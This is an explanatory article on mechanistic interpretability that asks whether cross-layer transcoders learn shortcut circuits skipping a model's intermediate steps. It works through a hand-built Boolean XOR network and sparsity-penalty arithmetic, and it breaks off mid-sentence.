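# Whether sparse transcoders learn shortcut circuits that skip a model's intermediate computation

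## What is a transcoder, and what would it mean for one to skip a step?

A transcoder is an auxiliary neural network that imitates one part of a language model in a form that people can read. Researchers train it to produce the same outputs as that part from the same inputs, while using only a few of its units at a time, and then study the transcoder instead of the original. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a model's behavior by its internal mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and covers transcoders as one of the tools for closing it.

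A transcoder can produce the right outputs without computing them the way the model does. A model might compute one result in an early layer and use it to compute another in a later layer, while the transcoder goes directly from the early inputs to the later result. Anyone who used the transcoder to explain the model would then describe a computation the model never performed.

### The residual stream and the MLP layers

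Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The MLP passes the vector at that position through many simple units, called neurons, and outputs a new vector of the same length.

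Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the MLP's update in layer $l$ as

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after attention has added its share and $x_{\text{pre}}$ is what the next layer receives. Since every part only adds, something that layer 2 wrote is normally still in the stream at layer 10, and layer 10 can read it without any help from the layers between.

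The neurons make an MLP layer nonlinear. A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function such as ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, any number of MLP layers in a row would amount to a single matrix multiplication, and it would make little sense to ask how many steps a computation has.

A single neuron in a model tends to respond to several unrelated things, so we usually can't understand the model by asking what each neuron stands for. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers look for features instead. A feature is one unit of a sparse dictionary, which is a separate and much wider network. It is active on few inputs and ideally stands for one concept, such as Texas.

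### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, define a sparse dictionary broadly enough to cover the main variants. It takes the model's activations at one place, expands them into a far longer list of features (often 32 times longer, or more), keeps nearly all of these at zero, and tries to reconstruct the activations at some target place. If the target is the place it started from, the dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. If it takes what goes into an MLP and tries to predict what comes out, it is a transcoder:

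$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has a row in the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines what activates it, and a column in the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, which determines what it adds to the output when active. The $b$ terms are constant offsets. Dunefsky and colleagues examined one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early open model, and found that the tokens best matching its encoder row were oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko and kowski. One can guess from the weights alone that the feature fires on European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

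The step from SAE to transcoder looks small. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two on an image-generating model, using identical architectures and training, except that the SAE's dictionary received the MLP's output and the transcoder's received its input. For a given number of active features, the transcoders were as accurate as the SAEs or modestly more accurate. Dunefsky and colleagues had found much the same for readability in language models. They inspected 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, another small open model, without knowing which kind they were looking at, and judged 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's interpretable.

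Transcoders support a different kind of claim than SAEs do. An SAE can show that a "Polish surname" feature is present before an MLP and that another feature is present after it. But it remains unclear how the MLP got from one to the other, because each SAE feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. An experiment on one sentence may show that the surname feature matters there, but not whether an English surname would have had the same effect. A transcoder replaces the neurons, and its features connect to those in other layers through weights that are the same for every input.

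Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes the move from SAEs to transcoders as a more radical change than researchers appreciated at the time. A mediocre SAE can make a model's computation hard to follow, but if its features are clear and account for the activations, they still validly describe what the activations contain. Using a transcoder also means accepting a mechanism, which can be wrong even when every feature is clear and the error is small.

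### From one layer to many

The simplest way to cover a whole model is to train a separate transcoder for each MLP, called a per-layer transcoder (PLT). These transcoders tend to learn the same concept repeatedly, because a concept often stays in the stream for many layers, and several layers may compute it jointly as if they were one large layer (cross-layer superposition). Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, sketch a case in which two features combine into a third over a couple of layers. One SAE per layer would need 13 features to describe this, even though three would be enough.

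Among their proposals was the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed into a working method at the AI company Anthropic. A CLT feature reads the stream at one layer and may write to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream that the original model's MLP reads at layer $\ell$, and $y^{\ell}$ that MLP's output. The feature activations at layer $\ell$ are

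$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

where JumpReLU passes on values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The prediction for layer $\ell$ then collects contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

For layer 3, written out, this is

$$\hat{y}^{3} = W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to 3}a^{1} + W_{\text{dec}}^{2\to 3}a^{2} + W_{\text{dec}}^{3\to 3}a^{3}$$

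Training adjusts all the matrices together so as to shrink the squared reconstruction error, summed over the $L$ layers,

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\big\|^2$$

plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Without the terms in which $\ell'$ differs from $\ell$, the CLT equation reduces to $\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell}a^{\ell}$, which is a PLT. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) treat the standard transcoder as a degenerate CLT that keeps its information within one layer. The extra decoders make a CLT substantially larger. The small model on which Ameisen and colleagues did much of their testing has 18 layers, 17 of them with an MLP, so its CLT has 153 decoder matrices, while a set of PLTs would have 17. Their largest CLT for that model had 10 million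 features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million.

The last of the three terms for layer 3 can be zero. If features at layer 1 can supply the whole of $\hat{y}^{3}$ through $W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to 3}$, the error at layer 3 is zero and the CLT needs no active features there, whatever the model's own third layer computes. Lindsey and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that a causal account built on such cross-layer features probably differs from the model's actual mechanism.

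### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Replacing every MLP's output with a transcoder reconstruction, while leaving the attention unchanged, produces a replacement model. It runs on text like the original but is a rough copy. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' best CLT replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate, since a small error in layer 1 changes the residual stream that layer 2 reads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes this way of running a replacement from one that feeds each layer the original model's residual stream. If the replacement copied each MLP's computation exactly, the two methods would give similar results.

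To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues patch the copy further. Their local replacement model fixes the attention patterns and the normalization factors (numbers that rescale the stream before a layer reads it) at the values they had in the original model on that prompt. It also adds an error node to each reconstruction, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. The patched copy then reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly, but only because the error nodes force the match. Ameisen and colleagues state explicitly that this match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism.

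An attribution graph maps the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on it, the error nodes and the likely next tokens, and its edges show how strongly one node drives another directly. With attention and normalization frozen, everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is linear, so the strength of an edge has an exact value. Leaving token positions out of the notation, the edge from a feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ to a feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ is

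$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{T} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of a stretch of layers, the matrix of derivatives that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. An edge's weight is the source's activation times an alignment. The alignment measures how well everything the source writes before the target reads, carried forward to the target's layer, lines up with the target's encoder row. If the activation is 2 and the alignment is 0.5, the edge has weight 1. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the explanation stops wherever a path leads back to one.

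In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas drive features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to drive features that promote the token Austin. A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about a fifth of the behavior explained, and then group similar features by hand. Even so, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

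The method has spread well beyond Anthropic. In their introduction to a joint report by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath treat attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that must then be tested with other experiments. According to the report, people have made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website. It also no longer takes a large company to train a CLT. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used the open-source library they describe in *CLT-Forge* to train one for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, in 17 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs.

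### How a step goes missing

A hop is one step in which a feature or an input causes another feature through a nonlinearity, regardless of how many layers the step crosses. For example, Dallas to Texas is one hop whether the Texas feature is one layer later or ten.

Some features cannot be computed in one step, and Ameisen and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's value is a sum of contributions from its inputs, plus a constant. Its values on 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore add up to the same total as its values on 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which makes five. So a feature that detects only "the sum is 5" cannot be computed directly from the digits. It needs intermediate features, which the model computes in one layer and uses in a later layer to compute something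 else. In Haiku's graphs for two-digit addition, these are features for particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and they drive later features for the sum.

Suppose the MLP in layer 1 computes an intermediate feature B from inputs A, and the MLP in layer 2 computes a final feature C from B. The model's circuit is A → B → C, which has two hops. A CLT has to reproduce both MLP outputs, so B must appear in its prediction for layer 1 and C in its prediction for layer 2. It could match the model's circuit by using a layer 1 feature that reads A and writes B, and a layer 2 feature that reads B and writes C. But the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^{1\to 2}$ also lets features that read A at layer 1 write directly to the layer 2 output. These features can write B into the first output and C into the second, so the circuit becomes A → B together with A → C. The CLT still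 reconstructs both outputs correctly, but its circuit no longer shows that C is computed from B.

The path from A straight to C is a shortcut circuit, a single-hop path in the transcoder that replaces a multi-hop path in the model and omits its intermediate features. The arithmetic limit does not rule it out. No single feature can detect "the sum is 5" from the digits, but separate features for 1+4, 2+3 and each other case can write the vector for five directly into the later layer's output. Together they replace the missing feature. A PLT has no decoder from layer 1 to layer 2, so it must have an active feature at layer 2 whenever it predicts anything there beyond a constant.

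In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) report this kind of rewriting in a small Boolean model whose true circuit they knew. They argue that common sparsity penalties encourage it.

### Reasoning or lookup

A CLT with a shortcut circuit lacks mechanistic faithfulness, which means reproducing a model's outputs through the same internal steps the model uses. Olah compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list, so the list alone doesn't show which one was used. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, likewise warns that a transcoder may look clear and predict well while relying on alternative strategies or memorization.

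Ameisen and colleagues measure this by intervening on both systems and comparing the effects. In the example above, this would mean changing B while leaving A as it is. C would then change in the model, because layer 2 computes it from B, but not in a CLT that has taken the shortcut, because the features that write C read from A. The difference does not show on ordinary inputs, where B always accompanies A.

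A skipped step matters when someone wants to know what process produced an answer. Haiku might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the ending of a similar sentence from its training data. These processes would behave differently on a city that seldom appears in such sentences, because the first requires only the city's state, while the second requires a memorized entry for that city. Lindsey and colleagues also suggest using attribution graphs to audit a model's reasoning for worrying steps that its answers do not reveal. A tool that drops intermediate steps would be of little help for this.

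Researchers tested the middle step in the Dallas example directly. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. So CLTs do find intermediate features, at least sometimes, and the model evidently uses the Texas ones. If the CLT had skipped them, the graph would have run straight from Dallas to Austin, and a reader would have concluded that the model had memorized the answer.

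Models do memorize, which makes a transcoder's shortcut circuits harder to identify. Lindsey and colleagues believe that Haiku's two-step reasoning about Dallas coexists with "shortcut" reasoning in the model itself, and a faithful transcoder ought to reproduce that shortcut. A direct edge in an attribution graph could accurately represent the model looking something up, or it could be a shortcut circuit that replaces two real steps, and the graph alone is not enough to tell which.

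## Has a transcoder been caught skipping a step that is known to exist?

Yes, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has been caught skipping a known step in one very small network. Showing this requires knowing that the step exists, and nobody has a complete list of the steps inside a real language model. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it, so they knew what every neuron computes and which later neuron uses the result. The CLT they trained on this network reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but never activated a feature in the second layer.

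Olah had already shown that a transcoder can depart from its model's mechanism, using a toy network that computes the absolute value of its input as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. That network has a single layer, so it has no intermediate feature for a transcoder to skip. Lange and colleagues built a network with the two or more layers needed to test for a skipped step.

### A network with two known steps

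The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so the whole expression is true when a differs from b and c also differs from d. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, which makes 16 possible inputs in all. There are two MLP layers with a residual stream running past them, and no attention. Lange and colleagues number the layers from 0. Layer 0 has four neurons,

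$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and layer 1 has one:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Neuron e equals 1 when a is +1 and b is −1, because a − b is then 2. For any other pair, a − b is 0 or −2 and the ReLU returns zero. Neuron f covers the reverse case, so e + f is 1 if a XOR b is true and 0 if it is false. In the same way, g + h gives c XOR d. Layer 1 adds the two results and subtracts 1, so the total is positive only when both are true.

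Take the input a = +1, b = −1, c = −1, d = +1, on which the expression is true:

- e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1
- f = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0
- g = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0
- h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1
- i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1

If c is +1 instead, it agrees with d. The neurons e and f keep their values because they depend only on a and b, but g and h are both ReLU(0 − 1) = 0. Then i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and the expression is false. Over the 16 inputs, both XORs are true on four, exactly one is true on eight, and neither is true on four.

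Each of the nine values from a to i has its own direction in the residual stream. The network is therefore much tidier than a language model, since no two concepts share a direction and the intermediate features are already known. The inputs a to d are still in the stream when layer 1 reads it, but the neuron i gives them zero weight and uses only e, f, g and h. Cutting the connection between the two layers makes the network fail. The true circuit therefore has two hops, from the inputs to e–h and from e–h to i.

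### What the CLT learned

Lange and colleagues ran all 16 inputs through the network and recorded each MLP's input and output. They trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer on this data until it converged. They also standardized the activations, rescaling them to a common mean and spread, so that errors in the two layers would count equally.

Each layer-0 feature in this CLT has two decoders, one for predicting e–h and one for predicting i. The CLT could still have copied the true circuit neuron for neuron, with four features at layer 0 and one at layer 1.

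Lange and colleagues trained several CLTs with different sparsity penalties. They found that with enough sparsity pressure and enough features, none of the CLT's layer-1 features is active on any of the 16 inputs. The prediction for i is still perfect because the layer-0 features supply it through their second decoder. In the example they analyze most closely, about two features are active at layer 0 on an average input, and none at layer 1. The average L0 over the two layers is therefore about 1.0 per layer, which doesn't reveal that layer 1 is unused.

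Only eight of the 32 features at layer 0 are ever active, and they work as a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true. On each of these inputs, a single feature is active, and it sets the four intermediate values and the final value at once. The other four features each respond when one of the XORs is false, and they set the corresponding intermediate values to zero. On inputs that make the expression false, two or three features are active, and their contributions to i cancel because the second decoder gives positive weights to the four true-case features and negative weights to the rest.

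This is the pattern A → B together with A → C from the earlier example, where a–d are A, e–h are B and i is C. Someone reading the circuit off this CLT would conclude that the two layers work in parallel from the same inputs, but in the network, layer 1 can't do anything useful without layer 0's output.

### What the PLT learned

Lange and colleagues also trained a PLT on the same network, with the same total L0 of about 2. It reconstructed both layers perfectly too, but its second layer works the way the network's does. The layer-1 encoder has nonzero weights only on e, f, g and h, and its features are active only on the four true inputs.

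| | The network | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of both layers | – | perfect | perfect |
| What the value of i comes from | e, f, g, h | a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h |
| When layer 1 is active | on the four true inputs | never | on the four true inputs |
| Hops from the inputs to i | two | one | two |

The comparison rules out two explanations for the CLT's empty layer: that the data lack what a transcoder needs to find the second step, and that a sparse dictionary would lose accuracy by representing that step at this level of sparsity.

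The PLT's design forces it to use layer 1, but not to read e–h there. Because a–d are still in the stream, its layer-1 features could have computed i from them and ignored e–h, forming another lookup table one layer later. Training happened to find the faithful solution in this case.

### A shortcut that can be checked by hand

The trained CLT's weights are awkward to follow on paper. A simpler set of features shows why a one-hop route to i exists at all. What follows is an illustration and not the solution that the CLT learned. Let s and t each be +1 or −1, and define four features at layer 0, one for each combination:

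$$p_{s,t} = \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big)$$

Each of the differences a − b and c − d is 2, 0 or −2, so the sum s(a − b) + t(c − d) reaches 4 only if a − b has the same sign as s and c − d has the same sign as t. On every other input, the sum is at most 2. After subtracting 3 and applying the ReLU, the feature equals 1 on exactly one of the 16 inputs and 0 on the other 15.

| Feature | The only input (a, b, c, d) that activates it | Layer-0 neurons active on that input |
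|---|---|---|
| $p_{+,+}$ | (+1, −1, +1, −1) | e and g |
| $p_{+,-}$ | (+1, −1, −1, +1) | e and h |
| $p_{-,+}$ | (−1, +1, +1, −1) | f and g |
| $p_{-,-}$ | (−1, +1, −1, +1) | f and h |

These are the four inputs on which the expression is true, so on all 16 inputs

$$p_{+,+} + p_{+,-} + p_{-,+} + p_{-,-} = i$$

For the true input worked through earlier, $p_{+,-}$ is ReLU(2 + 2 − 3) = 1 and the other three features are 0, so the features sum to 1. For the false input, c − d is 0 and the largest input to any of the four ReLUs is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1, so every feature is 0.

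Adding four more layer-0 features that copy e, f, g and h to the layer-0 prediction completes the CLT. The features $p_{s,t}$ write to the layer-1 prediction through the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^{0\to 1}$. Both predictions are then exact, and the CLT needs no layer-1 features.

A JumpReLU threshold can do the job of the −3 in the formula, even though the CLT equation given earlier has no constant offsets. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains its CLTs without offsets in the encoder or decoder. A feature that computes s(a − b) + t(c − d) with a threshold of 3 outputs 4 for its one input and zero for the rest, and a decoder weight of ¼ turns the 4 into 1. The illustration leaves out the standardization that Lange and colleagues applied. Standardizing shifts the zeros in the data to some other number, so a CLT without offsets has to activate at least one feature even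 when the raw target is zero. This may partly explain why their trained CLT has two or three features active on false inputs.

Four features is also the minimum, provided that each is active only on true inputs. The reason is the same as in the earlier argument about sums that equal 5. Take the true inputs (+1, −1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, −1, +1). Added position by position, they come to (2, −2, 0, 0). The false inputs (+1, −1, +1, +1) and (+1, −1, −1, −1) add up to exactly the same thing. A feature that is active on both true inputs must therefore be active on at least one of the false ones as well. The argument works for any pair of true inputs, so a feature that stays silent on false inputs can cover only one true input. (Fewer features can manage if they also fire on false inputs and cancel one another there.)

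The network needs only one neuron for the same job, because layer 0 has already reduced four cases to a count of true XORs. The shortcut uses four features, one for each case. The extra features don't increase a sparsity measure that counts active features, because only one of the four is active at a time.

### Is a one-step solution wrong if it gives the right answer?

Some readers of the work doubted that the CLT had done anything wrong. One layer is enough to compute this Boolean function, as the four features above show. These readers argued that if the CLT has found a one-layer solution that always gives the right output, it hardly matters that the original network used two layers.

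Lange and colleagues accept that the four true-case features would be enough to build a one-layer network for the function, but that would be a different network from the one they gave the CLT to explain. They think no one-layer CLT could be faithful here, however accurate, because the real circuit has two separate steps. A CLT is meant to teach people how the original model solved the task, and reconstruction is only a means to that.

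Another reader asked for a more practical demonstration. He argued that if the CLT has the wrong mechanism, it should give the wrong output on some inputs, and that inputs other than +1 and −1 are an obvious place to look. Lange and colleagues found the idea interesting but did not report such a test. They would not define faithfulness as giving the right outputs on unfamiliar inputs, because two ways of multiplying can agree even on numbers nobody has tried and still work differently. Olah makes the same point with sorting. The reader replied that he cared about unfaithfulness only to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

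The hand-built shortcut can stand in for the missing test, and it supports Lange and colleagues more strongly than one might expect. It agrees with the network on the 16 training inputs and also on every input whose four values lie anywhere between −1 and +1. On that whole range, both reduce to the same formula:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(|a-b| + |c-d| - 3\big)$$

In the network, e + f equals |a − b| − 1 when |a − b| is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for c and d. If |a − b| and |c − d| are both greater than 1, layer 1 subtracts a further 1, which gives the formula. If either is not, the other pair can contribute at most 1, so i is 0, which matches the formula. In the shortcut, only the feature whose signs match the two differences can be positive, and its value is given by the formula.

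So only inputs outside the range can expose this shortcut, and testing values such as 0.5 would not. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and i = 1, while the largest of the four shortcut features is ReLU(3 + 0 − 3) = 0. The trained CLT has other weights and might fail sooner, but two mechanisms can still match over a continuous range of inputs even though only one of them has a middle step.

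How much this matters depends on which predictions one wants. The lookup table is as good as the real circuit for predicting the network's answers on inputs like the ones in training, but it is no use for predicting what happens when the network is changed, for instance by removing e. Researchers usually build CLTs to predict the effects of such changes, and for that purpose the reply to the objection seems right.

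### How much can 16 inputs show?

The experiment came out of a one-week research sprint and tests a single Boolean function. The main limitation Lange and colleagues acknowledge is that the function has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table needs few features. The CLT had 32 features in its first layer alone, enough to give every input two of its own. They note that in a model with a much larger range of inputs, a lookup table may need more features than the CLT has, and the CLT might then have to learn the intermediate features.

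If the network had to check n pairs instead of two and report whether the members of every pair differ, it would need 2n neurons in layer 0 and still only one in layer 1. A shortcut made of features that each recognize one true input would need $2^n$ features, because each extra pair doubles the number of true inputs. With 10 pairs, it would take 1,024 features to replace one neuron. With 25 pairs, the network would have just 51 neurons, but the shortcut would need more than 33 million features, which is more than the largest CLT for Haiku has. Features that cancel one another could reduce the number, but they would be active on many more inputs, which a sparsity penalty discourages.

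Exact lookup tables for deep computations are therefore implausible in large models, but a CLT for a language model doesn't need an exact one. Real text contains only a small fraction of the combinations possible in principle, and some of them, such as a well-known city and its state, recur often. A CLT could store the common cases as shortcuts, keep an intermediate feature for the others, and leave the rarest to reconstruction error. The Boolean network can't show whether this happens, because all 16 of its inputs appear equally often in training and the CLT fits every one perfectly.

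The network is also simpler than a language model, which limits what one can infer from the experiment. Each of its intermediate features has its own direction and takes only two values on the training inputs, whereas features in a language model overlap with thousands of others. This overlap might make the true intermediate step harder for a transcoder to find, and a shortcut more likely. Or it might make the shortcut harder to learn too, because its many separate cases would be harder to tell apart. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

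A method's failure on a toy model can still be worth worrying about, and the essay *how far can observation take us* goes much further. It considers a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of two neurons each, and argues that a circuit-finding method that fails even once in a setting this easy is already broken, so nobody needs to wait for it to fail on a frontier model. The setting of Lange and colleagues is easier still in one respect, because they wrote the circuit themselves, whereas a trained XOR network has a known function but an unknown mechanism.

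Calling CLTs "broken" is too strong. The Texas features in Haiku show that a CLT can recover an intermediate step, and the Boolean CLT dropped its second layer when sparsity pressure was strong and it had more features than it needed. The Boolean result still refutes the claim that a CLT with perfect reconstruction and readable features must have the right circuit, but one counterexample doesn't show how often CLTs go wrong. Lange and colleagues then looked for signs of the same behavior in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2, where they had no known circuit to compare against.

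## Why does training reward the shortcut?

CLT training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on active features. In the Boolean network, the true two-step circuit and a lookup table can both bring the error to zero, so only the penalty can favor one over the other. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues argue that common penalties favor the lookup table because a feature that is already active can write to more layers with almost no increase in the penalty.

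### The sparsity penalty

Ameisen and colleagues add this term to the reconstruction error:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\big(c \cdot \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. The vector $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is its length, or norm. In a 17-layer CLT, a feature in the first layer has 17 decoder vectors, but the penalty depends on them only through this combined length.

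An inactive feature adds nothing to the penalty, because tanh(0) is 0. The penalty includes the norm because a CLT could otherwise reduce it by halving its activations and doubling its decoder vectors, with no change in output. The tanh function rises steeply at first, then levels off toward 1. Its value is about 0.76 at 1, 0.96 at 2 and 0.995 at 3. On any one input, a feature therefore can't add more than $\lambda$ to the penalty, however strongly it is active and however many layers it writes to.

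Ameisen and colleagues chose this penalty because, together with JumpReLU, it gave a modestly better trade-off between error and L0 than the alternatives they tried. They suspected other choices could do about as well. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds, which seemed to give interpretable graphs. For Haiku, they had to raise the penalty for larger CLTs to keep L0 from rising.

### Why an extra write is nearly free

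Suppose a feature writes with strength 1 to each of $N$ layers. By Pythagoras's theorem, the norm of its concatenated decoder is $\sqrt{N}$, which is 2 for four layers and 4 for sixteen. Writing to a seventeenth layer would add only about 0.12 to the norm. If 17 features each wrote to one layer with strength 1, their norms would add up to 17. Lange and colleagues base their argument on this difference between $\sqrt{N}$ and $N$.

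The tanh further reduces the penalty on a single feature relative to the penalty on separate features. With $c$ and the activations equal to 1, and leaving out the common factor $\lambda$, the penalty is just under 1 for a single feature that writes to 17 layers and about 13 for 17 separate features.

Weak writes add even less to the penalty. If a feature writes to one layer with norm $\sqrt{2}$ and to another with strength $x$, its joint norm is $\sqrt{2 + x^2}$. For $x = 0.1$, the second write adds less than 0.004 to the norm, so the penalty hardly pushes it back toward zero. Ameisen and colleagues also start training with small random values in every decoder, so each feature writes a little to every later layer from the beginning. The route past a layer therefore already exists, and training only has to strengthen it where that reduces the error.

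Other CLTs use TopK, which has no such penalty. It keeps the k features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The library of Draye and colleagues supports both methods. With TopK, the only drawback of keeping a feature is that it displaces another, and a feature that is already kept can make an extra write without displacing any more. In Zhuo and colleagues' version, the score is the activation times the norm of the concatenated decoder, so an extra write raises the score and makes the feature more likely to be kept.

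The extra decoders add computing time. Draye and colleagues report that decoding accounts for most of the arithmetic in a training step. But the loss doesn't include computing time.

Some evidence that dictionaries use lightly penalized writes comes from crosscoders, the broader family to which CLTs belong. A crosscoder's features can write to several targets, such as two layers or two versions of a model. Lindsey and colleagues (2024) compared two penalties on these writes. One adds up a separate norm for each target, and the other takes the norm of all the decoders together, as the CLT penalty does. They used the sum in their own experiments, although they found that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active features across the whole model. The sum removes the joint norm's lower penalty for putting several writes in one feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues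 (2025) point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the summed penalty treats one feature shared by two models and a separate feature for each model as equivalent.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that summing the norms produces features that write to only one of the two models, and that the joint norm does not. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured this for layers 12 and 16 of a language model, counting a feature as exclusive if it wrote more than nine times as strongly to one layer as to the other. With the joint norm or TopK, no features were exclusive. With summed norms, 28% were exclusive at the weakest penalty tested, but only about 1% at the strongest.

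So features do write to multiple layers when the training penalty for doing so is small. This doesn't show that they learn shortcuts, since a feature may write to two layers simply because the same concept is present in both.

### The cost on the Boolean network

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Lange and colleagues. They use the network's raw values, in which every active neuron outputs 1, with $c$, $\lambda$ and all activations set to 1.

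In the true circuit, each of the neurons e, f, g, h and i is active on 4 of the 16 inputs. A CLT that copies the circuit therefore has 20 activations over 16 inputs, or 1.25 per input. A lookup table can instead have one feature for each of the 12 inputs on which at least one XOR is true. Each feature writes everything that both layers should output on its input. The other 4 inputs need no feature because every neuron is at zero on them. This gives 12 activations over 16 inputs, or 0.75 per input.

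PLTs could also use such a table in layer 0. But they would need an active feature in layer 1 on the four true inputs, which brings the average back up to 1.0.

| Solution | Active features per input | Penalty per input |
|---|---|---|
| True two-step circuit | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Lookup table in PLTs | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Lookup table in a CLT | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Only half of the CLT's saving in active features comes from skipping the second step. The other half comes from merging, because on a true input one feature writes both e and g, where the circuit uses two neurons. PLTs can also make this second saving. Merging resembles feature absorption, which Ameisen and colleagues list among the known limitations of SAEs. If an "elephant" feature also writes the direction for "animal", the "animal" feature can stay inactive whenever an elephant is mentioned, and the dictionary uses one fewer active feature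 without losing accuracy.

Skipping a step reduces the number of active features only if the CLT adds the later write to a feature that is active anyway. The hand-built shortcut from the previous section uses four features for e to h and four more for i, and it averages 1.25 active features per input, the same as the true circuit.

Consider the lookup feature for the input (+1, −1, +1, −1). To predict layer 0 it has to write e and g, so its norm is $\sqrt{2}$. If it also writes i into the layer-1 prediction, its norm becomes $\sqrt{3}$, and the added cost is

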